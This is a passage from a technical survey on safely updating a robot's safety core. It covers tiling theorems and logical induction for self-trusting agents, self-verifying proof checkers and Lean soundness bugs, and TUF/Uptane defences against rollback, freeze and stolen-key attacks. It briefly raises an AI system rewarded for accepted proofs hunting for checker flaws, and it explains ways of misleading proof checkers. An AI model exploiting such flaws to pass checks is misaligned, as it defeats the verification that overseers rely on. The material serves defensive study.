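Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, deals with the first objection. It is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes for longer. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true. It sets these prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Demski and colleagues contrast this with the traditional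 standard of rationality, under which nobody should be able to construct a set of bets that is sure to lose an agent money. That standard is too strict for an agent still working out what its beliefs imply, because someone who has calculated further can exploit such an agent.

One consequence is a form of self-trust. Roughly, if 𝔼ₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n and f(n) is some later day, then

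𝔼ₙ(A, given that the price of A on day f(n) exceeds p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, in the limit as n grows". On learning that its later self will give A a probability above 70%, the inductor gives A at least about 70% now. It can defer in this way without knowing what calculations its later self will do, which is Vingean reflection for beliefs. The exact theorem blurs the cutoff at p slightly, so that a sentence about tomorrow's price cannot exploit a sharp boundary.

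The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it sets no date by which the robot's judgement of its successor will be good enough. The published algorithm is also far too slow to run on anything interesting. Finally, the guarantee covers only beliefs. An agent still needs a rule for acting on them, and Demski and colleagues found that logical induction did not support a satisfactory version of the rule they wanted.

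### Agents with nothing to gain from changing themselves

That rule comes from updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Under the usual decision theories, an agent that sees heads refuses, since paying can no longer help. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the same agent would rewrite itself to follow that policy if it could. An updateless agent already follows it and has no need to rewrite itself.

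Demski and colleagues turn this into theorems about tiling. They define trust so that one version of an agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. They assume throughout that the world is "fair", meaning that an agent's rewards depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks.

The proof takes a few lines for an agent that chooses its entire policy in one calculation. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, and in a fair world the two have equal value. But this agent makes every decision in advance, so it never has to trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee.

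A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and its expectations about its other choices can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose it must choose twice between a green and a red button and cannot remember the first choice. It receives $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it picks red, and it would gain by rewriting itself. The second theorem assumes that no such traps exist, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* gives a reason to take these traps seriously, drawing on work about human willpower in which a person who has often given in to temptation expects to do so again and therefore avoids making commitments.

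The third theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. The proof compares a self-modification, which forces some later response, with merely pretending to modify:

1. In a fair world, modifying is worth the same as pretending to, provided the agent would later give the forced response anyway.
2. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best pair available.
3. The agent expects its later self, choosing by the same rule, to do at least as well as the best pair.
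4. It knows that its later self will in fact choose by that rule, so the best ordinary action is worth at least as much as the modification.

The result is Vingean in form because the agent does not need to know what its later self will do. It depends mostly on step 3, which requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. An agent that overestimates its later self also satisfies this assumption, and so leaves itself unchanged for a bad reason. The theorem shows only that an agent will not want to change, whatever its goal is, so it could apply to a robot that wants to drive too fast as well as to a careful one.

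The theorem also covers only very small modifications. Each one changes the response to exactly one observation, always succeeds, and cannot trigger further modifications. Replacing a safety core changes the response to many observations at once, and the installation may fail halfway. Demski and colleagues think they can relax these limits considerably, but expect some to remain for agents that learn, because an agent cannot observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

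Demski's sequel, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the special category of self-modifying actions that always work. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to a robot's situation, where a power cut or a corrupted download can interfere with an update that was meant to be safe.

A later extension tackles step 3. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. The error passes through the rest of the proof without growing, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. If the agent learns from repeated experience, and its errors in rounds 1 to T are ε₁, …, ε_T, then

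(ε₁ + … + ε_T)/T → 0 as T grows.

This removes the need for perfect foresight, but an average can shrink to zero while mistakes continue forever. An agent that errs in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies the formula. In a safety core, one of those mistakes could be approving a successor without a speed limit. The proof also needs conditions on how the agent's choices affect one another. The extension can relax these conditions if the agent accepts a policy that is less than the best, or if it explores by trying actions to learn their value. Neither option is attractive for a machine working near people, and exploration is the more alarming.

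Combining these theorems with logical induction has proved difficult. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then. In the essay *coherent care*, Demski counts the need for a prior (a set of starting beliefs) as a real drawback of updateless decision theory and treats the next tiling theorem as still to be worked out. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, the newer plan lets agents update on what they learn. It represents human progress and AI progress as two logical inductors and aims to determine when one should trust the other.

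### How the escapes compare

A maker who needed an escape now would have to choose a proof-based method, because the probabilistic methods either cannot be run or guarantee too little at any given moment. Parametric polymorphism suits a speed limit best, because every version keeps the same true theory and people can supply the one conclusion that the machine cannot reach with this method.

| Proposal | Strength kept | Endless succession | Usable decisions | Bounded computation |
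|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending theories | At least PA, plus a probable falsehood about ZFC | Yes | Yes, by proof before action | Yes, for checking proofs |
| Parametric polymorphism | Full: one theory for all versions | Yes | Yes, for goals that divide into steps | Yes, for checking proofs |
| Weaver's assertibility | Full, but conclusions are assertible instead of true | Only with the nonstandard numbers of layers | Yes, through the box rule | Yes, for checking proofs |
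| Willard's arithmetics | Cannot prove that products always exist | Not shown | No: consistency does not make a command safe | Yes, but proofs can be very long |
| Ahrenbach's belief logic | Agents may not believe that they believe | Not addressed | No rule for acting | Not addressed |
| Probabilistic reflection | Full, with immeasurably small errors | Not shown | Agents may procrastinate | No: no program can compute it |
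| Logical induction | Full, in the limit | For beliefs only, in the limit | No rule for acting | Computable, but far too slow |
| Demski and colleagues' third theorem | Same decision rule throughout | Only for changes to one response | Yes, given the coordination assumptions | No: needs exact or inflated values for later choices |
| *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* | Same decision rule, with errors that vanish on average | Only for changes to one response | Yes, with extra conditions or exploration | Limited time in principle |

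## Proof checkers that have verified or replaced themselves

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis began as a doctoral project, replaces its own proof checker ten times during start-up. Before each replacement, the current checker must accept a proof about the next one. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the proof does not have to show that the new checker's theorems are true.

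### How Milawa hands over to a stronger checker

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. About 800 of them form the Level 1 checker, which accepts only proofs written in the logic's most basic steps. The rest handle commands, including "switch", which installs a new checker.

Proofs in basic steps are long. To get from "A or B" to "B or A", a Level 1 proof must:

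1. start from A ∨ B;
2. write down ¬A ∨ A, which one of the basic rules allows;
3. apply the cut rule, which combines the two into B ∨ A.

The Level 2 checker accepts this as a single step, and has 25 other shortcuts of the same sort. Before the kernel will switch to it, Level 1 must accept a proof of what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim:

*Whenever the new checker accepts a proof of A, there exists a proof of A that Level 1 would accept.*

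Davis proved this one shortcut at a time. For each, he wrote a function that expands the shortcut into basic steps, then proved that the expansion is always valid and ends in the right formula. Once Level 1 has checked these proofs, the kernel uses Level 2 for every later proof, including the proof of fidelity for Level 3. Later levels add rules for equality, splitting into cases and rewriting, and Level 11 accepts a whole sequence of proof-search tactics as one step. Every fidelity claim compares the new level with Level 1, whichever level checks the proof, so small departures from the logic cannot build up along the chain.

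According to ACL2's *MILAWA*, the final prover finds the proof that admits Level 2 and writes it in a form Level 1 can check, then does the same for the levels above.

The intermediate levels are there because a direct jump from Level 1 to Level 11 would need an impossibly large proof. Davis and Myreen show the effect by building one moderately difficult proof at each level:

| Checker | Size of the proof (million list cells) | Time to check |
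|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Building it failed after using more than 25 GB of memory | – |
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| Level 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| Level 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| Level 10 | 58 | 8 minutes |
| Level 11 | 27 | 3 minutes |

The savings differ from proof to proof. The full sequence contains 13,563 theorems and fills 8.4 GB.

### Why "proves nothing new" is enough

□₁A means "Level 1 has a proof of A", and □₂A means the same for Level 2. The fidelity claim is □₂A → □₁A. Both sides of the implication are about what a checker accepts, so the claim does not include the step from "A is provable" to "A", which Löb's theorem restricts. The kernel takes that step in practice when it records A as a theorem after Level 2 accepts it, even though nobody has written out the Level 1 proof.

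This is safe only if the logic is sound. If the kernel's logic were PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the kernel could prove that every sentence has a proof. It could therefore prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts anything, and would install that checker.

A fidelity proof also cannot justify moving to a stronger logic, because the fidelity claim is false if the new checker has an extra axiom that Level 1 cannot prove. The warehouse robot's maker could use this method to install a checker that accepts a standard braking calculation in one step. But if the old axioms put the brakes' deceleration at 2 m/s², the maker could not use it to install a checker that assumes 1 m/s², even if engineers had measured that value carefully.

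Fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a checker is useful. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejects every proof would be safe to install. Such a checker could also end the chain of replacements, because it would reject the fidelity proof for any later one. A robot core upgraded this way might always keep to its speed limit but never accept another update.

### Checking the first checker

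Davis's dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, relied on people to check Level 1, which was meant to be simple enough to review like ordinary mathematics. Davis and Magnus Myreen later verified Level 1 with HOL4, a separate proof assistant. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that a Lisp system called Jitawa runs the source code correctly. The last result matters for self-replacement because a fidelity proof is about a mathematical function, while the kernel runs a compiled program that is supposed to match that function.

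Jitawa consists of 8,200 verified machine instructions and a few hundred unverified lines that start it up. Milawa's start-up sequence takes five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on a fast ordinary Lisp. Building and verifying both systems took about four person-years.

The work exposed two minor bugs in the kernel, both also present in the dissertation's text. Davis and Myreen could not see how either would lead to a false theorem, but many careful readers had missed them in code written to be obviously correct. This is a reason to doubt that people can vouch for a safety core's checker just by reading it, even if it is 800 lines long.

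### Higher-order logic checked in itself

HOL4 could prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL4 uses a stronger one, higher-order logic (HOL), which lets proofs quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects. HOL Light, a smaller relative of HOL4, implements the same logic. In both systems, only a small kernel can create theorems. HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines long.

In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to examine a detailed model of that kernel. Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof in HOL that HOL is consistent, so Harrison proved two neighbouring results:

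- **HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.** Without that axiom, the logic's basic type of individuals can have just one member. Every type built from it is then finite, and all of them fit inside a single infinite set, which full HOL can supply.
- **HOL with one extra axiom proves that full HOL is consistent.** Full HOL has types for the whole numbers, for sets of whole numbers, for sets of those sets, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold them all, so the added axiom asserts that one exists. Standard set theory proves this, so the axiom is not a risky one.

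The first result is useful even though it covers only the weaker system, which lacks the axiom of infinity. Almost all the implementation bugs found in HOL provers have involved renaming variables. For instance, carelessly replacing y with x in the function that sends every x to y gives the function that sends every x to itself. Such a mistake produces a contradiction with or without the axiom, so checking the weaker system is a good way to find it.

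Harrison's model left out the rules for making definitions and did not fully match the program. *Metamath Zero* (2019), which compares several self-verifying provers, notes that the translation from program to model was unverified and that a user could break soundness by altering text strings in place.

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues closed much of this gap. They added definitions and proved that HOL's rules are sound, meaning that in any model where a rule's premises hold, so does its conclusion. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the result does not include a claim that a model exists. They then produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical definition, and proved that the kernel creates only valid theorems.

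Candle extends the guarantee to a whole prover. It is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar verified it in HOL4. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the final theorem covers the machine code and guarantees that every fact the program exports is valid in HOL. The guarantee applies to what Candle sends through one output channel that the kernel controls. A robot core that used Candle to approve updates would have to rely only on that channel.

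Candle has still not verified itself, since HOL4 checked the proof. Kumar and colleagues had suggested replaying such a proof in the verified program, which would come closer to self-verification than any prover had at the time. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that even then, people would have to trust the prover that checked the proof.

### From "provable" to "true" inside HOL

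Milawa avoids the soundness schema, whereas Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, obtained a version of it by making a stronger assumption. They distinguish outer HOL, the logic that HOL4 runs, from inner HOL, a mathematical description of HOL written inside outer HOL. Their principle is that if the encoded form of a statement is provable in inner HOL, the statement holds in outer HOL.

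The soundness theorem shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar then construct a model in which the inner symbols match the outer ones, so a statement that is true in this model is also true outside it. For example, given the expression "the successor of x", their program produces a theorem that the inner expression refers to the model's copy of the real successor of x.

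The model needs a universe of sets as large as a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that the usual operations on smaller sets cannot reach. Standard set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that such a size exists, so this assumption is stronger than Harrison's axiom. It is also available only in outer HOL, so a successor that reasons in inner HOL could not use it to trust the next agent, which is the same descending tower of theories, now in working software.

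To get around this, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an endless hierarchy of such cardinals and implemented model polymorphism, which lets a proof use the reflection step repeatedly. They intended it for systems that can replace all of their own code, including the code that does the replacing, while always keeping some safety property. The paper did not include such a system. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives toy agents as the next goal and reports that the programming ran into difficulties the earlier theory had not revealed.

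### Coq and Lean

Coq, now called Rocq, is a proof assistant based on a type theory, so it checks a proof by checking that an expression has the right type. Kumar and colleagues mention early work by Bruno Barras, who used Coq to prove that a reduced version of its logic is sound. The MetaCoq project, now MetaRocq, later wrote a type checker for most of Coq's core language and proved in Coq that the checker follows the language's rules.

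That proof assumes, as an axiom, that computation with well-typed expressions always terminates. This implies that the logic is consistent, so Coq cannot prove the axiom without assuming something more. The first version also omitted a few features of the real kernel, including its module system. MetaCoq can therefore show that a new checker follows the rules, but people still have to accept the rules themselves.

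*Lean4Lean* describes a similar project for Lean, the proof assistant whose two kernel bugs of July 2026 were mentioned earlier. The new checker is written in Lean and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but only parts of the checker have been proved correct. The work has exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed. The developers plan to use the project to justify future changes to Lean's kernel and logic, which would make it a regular part of replacing a widely used checker.

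### Bugs that let false proofs through

In a 2006 talk, Harrison described what he called the robust view, that provers have bugs but these are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. His paper records at least one exception, in which a bug led to an announcement that a prover had solved an open problem.

Another came on 25 July 2026, with a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof exploited the second of Lean's July bugs, and a week-old copy of the independent checker nanoda also accepted it because of an unrelated flaw in nanoda. On 28 July the disproof was reduced to a proof of False, and Lean's developers had a repair ready within an hour of the report.

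*postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* traces the fault to a missing check on type parameters. Lean lets users define new types with parameters. When one such type appeared inside another, the kernel built a simplified helper type that left out any parameter the type's contents never mentioned. The kernel never checked the omitted parameters, so someone could put an invalid expression in one. Lean's ordinary front end catches the invalid expression, but a program can send the definition straight to the kernel.

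The robust view still seems right about accidents, which are its subject. It is much less reassuring when an attacker, or an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof, is searching for a proof that the checker will wrongly accept. AI can also help with that search, as it did for the bug fixed on 22 July.

The first bug was the less serious of the two. According to Lean's developers, hostile code could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. They warn that the second bug gets past comparator too. The release notes for a later version of Lean list further repairs to the kernel. According to those notes, some of the bugs also affect comparator unless users run an external checker such as nanoda as well.

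Current practice is therefore to check untrusted proofs with comparator and then with at least one independently written kernel. The Collatz case shows that every checker also has to be up to date, since nanoda's developers had fixed its bug only shortly before. A robot with a checker fixed in permanent memory would have kept accepting the forged proof. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* treats the affair as a lesson about how much code belongs in a kernel, and adds that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

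The software around a small, correct kernel can still mislead the user. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed Lean displaying the tick marks of a successful check beside a nonsensical proof of that theorem. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the firm had found a flaw outside the kernel, in a low-level function that cuts up strings. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

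### What people still have to trust

Even the strongest of these results requires trust in several things. Davis and Myreen list HOL4 and the software that runs it, their model of the processor, the operating system that passes input to Milawa, and the definitions that give their final theorem its meaning. Exporting HOL4's proofs for other programs to check reduces the need to trust HOL4, because those programs could expose a bug they don't share. The Metamath Zero project tries to reduce the trusted part of a self-verifying prover to the verifier's program file and the statement of the theorem that the verifier is correct.

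The statement cannot be dropped, because someone has to read it and decide that it means what they want. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows how a reader can be misled. One line of Lean redefines the plus sign for whole numbers as multiplication. Lean then accepts a theorem that it displays as 1 + 0 = 0, and the official checking tools accept it too, because 1 × 0 is 0. An update to the warehouse robot could likewise redefine the "at most" sign in its speed limit. To prevent this, the core's checker would need to take the definitions of such symbols from a protected file and refuse any that arrive with the update.

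## Update protocols that survive stolen keys: TUF and Uptane

Even a perfect proof checker would accept an out-of-date core. The proof of the warehouse robot's original core, for example, stays valid after heavier loads have weakened the brakes. An attacker could send the robot this old core with its genuine signature, and both the proof and the signature would pass their checks. The robot also needs a way to determine which version is current, even after somebody has stolen a signing key.

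### Update systems in 2010

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) studies the updaters of several Linux distributions, Firefox, Google's desktop programs and others. It assumes an attacker who holds at least one trusted key and can answer a device's requests, perhaps by running a copy of the download server. The attacker succeeds if the device installs or keeps anything other than the newest version.

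Such an attacker doesn't have to write malicious code. In a rollback attack, the device installs an old, validly signed version with a known flaw. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the device the same old response, so it never learns that a newer version exists. A mix-and-match attack combines genuine files that were never released together, such as a new core and an old table of braking distances. The Update Framework's *Security* adds the fast-forward attack, which raises the recorded version number so high that every later update looks old.

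Every system in the 2010 study that used signed files relied on a single key's signature. None used signed files to show that its list of updates was recent. Four of the 16 set-ups had no protection against freezing, and most of the others depended on a secure connection to the server. An intruder on the server could use the key that secured that connection.

In August 2008, an intruder got into the server where Fedora, a Linux distribution, signed its software. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed it on that server. Fedora then sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have had. That month, someone also used a signing system at Red Hat, another Linux distributor, to sign malicious versions of a remote-login program. Red Hat believed that the key never left its special hardware, but it had no secure way to make users' machines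 stop trusting those packages. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat being able to get files signed as equivalent to having the key.

### Four roles and five checks

Their remedy was The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of an updater for the anonymity network Tor. It divides signing among four roles with separate keys:

| Role | What its keys sign |
|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys trusted for every role, including root itself |
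| Targets | The size and hash of each update file |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is current |

The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows only the snapshot and timestamp keys to be online, where a server can use them automatically. The root and targets keys should stay offline, for example in a safe. Any role can use threshold signing, which requires signatures from at least k of n named keys.

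When the robot looks for an update, it notes the time and then makes these checks in order:

1. **Root.** It fetches any newer root files, one version at a time, and checks that the last one has not expired.
2. **Timestamp.** It checks the signature against the keys in the root file, and rejects a timestamp file that has expired or has a lower version number than the last one it accepted.
3. **Snapshot.** The file must match the timestamp file, have valid signatures and be in date. No targets file on its list may have disappeared or gone back to a lower version.
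4. **Targets.** This file must match the snapshot, have enough signatures and be in date.
5. **The update itself.** Its size and hash must match the targets file. Only then does the robot pass it to the installer.

The timestamp file identifies one snapshot, which identifies one set of targets files. A robot with a fresh timestamp file can therefore verify that the snapshot and targets files are current and belong together.

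Samuel and colleagues worked out what a thief who can also answer a device's requests could do with each role's keys (they called the snapshot role "release"):

| Roles the thief controls | Install malicious code | Freeze updates | Mix and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | For a limited time | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | For a limited time | Yes |
| Targets | No | No | No |
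| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | For a limited time | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table makes the targets role look safer than it is. Anyone who breaks into the update server may get both the timestamp and snapshot keys, and would then need only the targets keys to send malicious updates to every robot. Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for root and targets, and single keys for timestamp and snapshot. They also suggest generating keys with different software, because one faulty program could make all of them guessable.

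Expiry dates limit freezing, but they create a problem that Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the most controversial part of the design. If no fresh timestamp file arrives, perhaps because an attacker has cut the connection or the maker's server has failed, someone has to decide whether the software should stop, show a warning or carry on. A safety core should keep enforcing its speed limit. It could also alert the staff and make the robot drive more slowly until a fresh file arrives.

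Expiry dates also depend on the robot's clock. An attacker who controls the clock can set it back so that old files look current, or forward so that every file looks expired. Uptane's deployment advice for vehicles is not to take the time from civilian GPS, because attackers often forge its signals.

### Replacing the root keys

Suppose version 1 of the robot's root file trusts keys A, B and C, and requires signatures from any two of them. The person who holds A leaves the company, so the maker prepares version 2, which trusts B, C and D, again any two. A robot with version 1 accepts version 2 only if the new file has:

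- signatures from two of A, B and C, to satisfy version 1;
- signatures from two of B, C and D, to satisfy version 2.

B and C can meet both conditions alone. If C's holder is away, A, B and D can meet them together, since A and B satisfy the old rule and B and D satisfy the new one.

The old rule stops outsiders from writing a root file that trusts their own keys and signing it with them. The new rule catches mistakes. Without it, A and B could approve a version 2 in which someone had miscopied both C and D. Only B would then work, so nobody could ever produce the two signatures needed for version 3. The new rule doesn't catch every mistake, because B and C could still approve a file with a faulty D, which would leave the maker with no spare key.

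A robot stored for two years may still have version 1 of the root file when the maker has reached version 5. It fetches version 2 and checks it under the rules of versions 1 and 2, then checks version 3 under the rules of versions 2 and 3, and so on up to version 5. It can accept expired files along the way, since only the last one's expiry date matters. The maker must keep every root file available for as long as a robot might need it. Unlike the descending tower of theories, this chain can continue forever, because each root file gives its keys the same powers as the one before.

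The robot must also be able to read the new files. Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software, warned in *New TUF Trust Root and Client Compatibility* that older versions of its signing tool would not work with a new root file in an updated format. A robot whose update code is in permanent memory could likewise be unable to read a new root file, even if every signature is valid.

A thief with only key A cannot change the root file. B and C can sign version 2, which removes A. If the thief later steals B, robots that have version 2 are still safe, because A no longer counts. But the robot in storage still trusts version 1, so a thief who can answer its requests can give it a forged version 2 signed with A and B. The expiry date on version 1 doesn't prevent this, because the robot ignores that date while it looks for the next version. Retired keys remain dangerous until every device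 has stopped trusting them, so the maker should destroy them.

A thief who has A and B before the change can do the same to every robot within reach. The forged version 2 names the thief's own keys for all four roles, so the thief can then install anything. The maker cannot repair this by publishing the genuine version 2, because the robot already has a version 2 and will next accept only a version 3 signed with the thief's keys.

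Other roles normally rely on someone above them to replace their keys. Mehnert (2017), in *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, proposed letting them replace their own. If Alice, Bob and Charlie sign a project's releases, any two of them could add Dan without asking the root keyholders. Devices would reject any chain of replacements that leads back to an earlier set of keys, so a developer could deliberately create such a loop to revoke a stolen key. But the group could also create a loop by accident, for example by returning to its earlier keys after Evelyn joins and later leaves. In the root role, a loop would permanently disable the whole repository.

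### Uptane's two repositories

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, and different cars need different combinations of software. Choosing the right files for each car requires an automatic service with online keys. An attacker who took over that service could send malicious code to the whole fleet.

Uptane, a version of TUF for road vehicles first published as a standard in 2019, uses two repositories. The Image repository contains all the approved software, and people sign its targets files with offline keys. The Director repository looks up each vehicle in a database and signs instructions about what that vehicle should install. Under **full verification**, a control unit checks the signed files from both repositories and installs software only if they agree on its hash and length. They should also agree on which hardware the software suits and on its release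 counter, which helps prevent rollback. A thief who controls only the Director can choose among approved files but cannot add a new one.

Some control units are too slow or have too little memory for full verification. Uptane lets them use **partial verification**, which checks only the Director's targets file. The main unit that downloads updates for the others must do full verification, so it would normally stop a malicious file before passing it on. But a thief with the Director's targets key who can also send messages on the car's internal network could install malicious code directly on a partially verifying unit. Such a unit also doesn't process root files in the usual way, so it has no fully secure way to stop trusting a stolen key.

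This matters for safety cores because engineers like to run them on small, simple processors, which are the most likely to need partial verification. If the core ran on such a chip, the robot's planner could be better protected against forged updates than the core that guards people from it. The maker should pay for a processor that can do full verification, or make the core's chip updatable only by a technician with physical access.

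### Rollback protection and the last good version

TUF assigns version numbers to its signed lists, so someone with enough keys can sign a new list that includes an old core. Uptane gives the software itself a release counter, and a fully verifying unit rejects any file whose counter is lower than that of the installed version. An attacker who has stolen the Director's keys cannot raise the counter, because the Image repository's offline keys also sign it.

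The robot must store the highest number it has accepted. If it keeps that number in ordinary storage, an attacker who can rewrite the storage can reset the number. *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, a design document by Ban from the chip company Arm, describes a hardware counter that only trusted code can raise. The counter can't be lowered, keeps its value without power, and stops at its maximum instead of returning to zero.

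Ban recommends keeping this security counter separate from the ordinary version number and raising it only when a release fixes a security flaw. The boot loader, the program that starts the rest of the software, accepts a file whose counter equals or exceeds the stored value, so engineers can move freely between releases that share a counter value. The counter also fills more slowly, which is useful because a full counter can no longer distinguish new releases from old ones.

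When a new core behaves badly, safety engineers often want to return to the last version that worked, which this mechanism forbids. To make this return possible, many devices have two installation slots, and the updater writes the new version into the spare slot and leaves the old one alone. With SWUpdate, an open-source updater, the boot loader should count failed attempts to start the new version and return to the old one after too many. *Update Rollback* describes a service from the company Foundries.io that sends both the system software and its applications back together if either fails, so the device doesn't end up with a mixture of old and new versions.

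The stored counter can prevent a device from falling back to its old slot. In an example from Android's boot-checking system, the software in slot A has a rollback index of 42 and the software in slot B has 43. The device refuses to start software whose index is below the stored counter. If it raises the counter to 43 as soon as slot B is ready, slot A will no longer start. If it keeps the counter at 42, slot A still works as a fallback, but an attacker can also use version 42 to attack the device.

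Ban's compromise is to raise the hardware counter only after the new version has run and passed a health check. The timing is hard to get right. Altenbach, in *boot*, corrected a fault in the widely used boot loader MCUboot that appeared when a power cut or other interruption stopped an upgrade partway. After finishing the upgrade, the boot loader failed to detect that the new version was still awaiting confirmation, so it raised the counter at once and the device could not return to the old version if the new one failed.

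A health check is also weak evidence that a safety core works. It can confirm that the core starts, reads its sensors and answers commands, but like any trial run it may not include a real emergency. A fault may appear a month after the new version has passed the check and the counter has gone up.

The usual answer then is to reissue the old code under a new version number. Suppose release 7 of the robot's core fixes a flaw that let outsiders blind a sensor by radio, but makes the robot brake so sharply that loads fall on people nearby. The maker signs the code of release 6 as release 8, with a higher counter. Uptane's deployment advice favors this method, although it is cumbersome because the holders of the offline keys must take part. Never raising the counters is simpler, but it lets anyone who controls the Director install any obsolete version.

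Reissuing works well for verified code. If the counter is in the signed description rather than the program, release 8's code is identical to release 6's, and the old proof still covers it. The maker must still check that the proof's assumptions about the brakes and sensors hold. Release 8 also brings back the radio flaw, so someone has to judge which danger is worse. While they decide and collect signatures, the robots need a safe state that doesn't depend on either release. For a warehouse robot, that can be switching off the motors.

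### When a thief has the root keys

Xu (2023), a developer working on vehicle updates, described the worst case in a November post to TUF's mailing list, *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*. In Xu's scenario, a thief uses the system's only root key to sign a false version 4 of the root file and install malicious software. The vehicles would then reject both the genuine version 4 and any version 5 the manufacturer signed. Recalling millions of vehicles would be too expensive, so Xu proposed erasing every root file on them and rebuilding the chain from version 1.

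Justin Cappos, one of TUF's designers, replied that organizations typically keep about five root keys in hardware devices, require two or three of them, and use them every six months or so, mainly to confirm that they still have them. He had not heard of such a theft. He also objected that the plan would mean trusting the version 1 keys forever, even if they later proved easy to guess or a quantum computer could break them. The instruction to erase the files would also have to run on vehicles that the thief already controls, where the malicious software could ignore it.

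TUF's specification treats safe recovery as nearly impossible once an attacker has stolen enough root keys to meet the signing threshold. Even for much less serious thefts, Uptane advises bringing vehicles to a dealer, because without trusted hardware it is hard to be sure that a remote repair has reached a compromised unit. The owner of a few hundred warehouse robots could at least send a technician to each one, but a manufacturer with millions of cars should decide how it would pay for a recall before it chooses its root keys.

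The maker can also lose keys without anyone stealing them, which Sigstore considers more likely than a leak. If a root file needs signatures from any two of keys A, B and C, the maker can lose one key and replace it. If it loses two, nobody can sign another root file, and the robots accept updates signed with the existing targets keys only until the current root file expires. Uptane suggests that the file could expire after a year, while Samuel and colleagues think several years is reasonable for some projects. A longer period gives the maker more time to reach every robot by hand, but also lets an attacker who withholds new root files keep robots trusting old keys for longer.

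### Approved but unsafe updates

These checks establish that the right people approved a file and that it is current, but not that it is safe. Samuel and colleagues assume that the software's developers have secure internal processes, and Uptane's standard explicitly excludes from its scope malicious code inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build the software. If the proper keyholders sign a core with the mistaken 0.3 m rule, every robot will install it.

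A core could require a proof as well as signatures. The proof would stop a thief with stolen keys from installing code that breaks the specification, and the signatures and counters would stop someone from sending an old core whose proof is still valid. The combination works only if the stolen keys cannot also replace the specification or the proof checker. If the root keys control those, a thief with enough root keys can remove the proof requirement and install anything.

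## Who may authorize a change: threshold keys, two-person rules and public logs

If the root keys can change the robot's specification and proof checker, every other safeguard depends on the people who hold those keys. The maker has to decide how many keys to issue, how many a change requires, and who else can see the change before robots install it.

### How many keys to require

Suppose five people hold one key each, and a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given key, independently of the others. The chance of getting three particular keys and missing the other two is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.011%. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, so the chance of exactly three thefts is about 0.113%. Adding the much smaller chances of four or five gives 0.12%. In general, with n keys and a risk p for each, the chance that a thief holds at least k is

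Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n.

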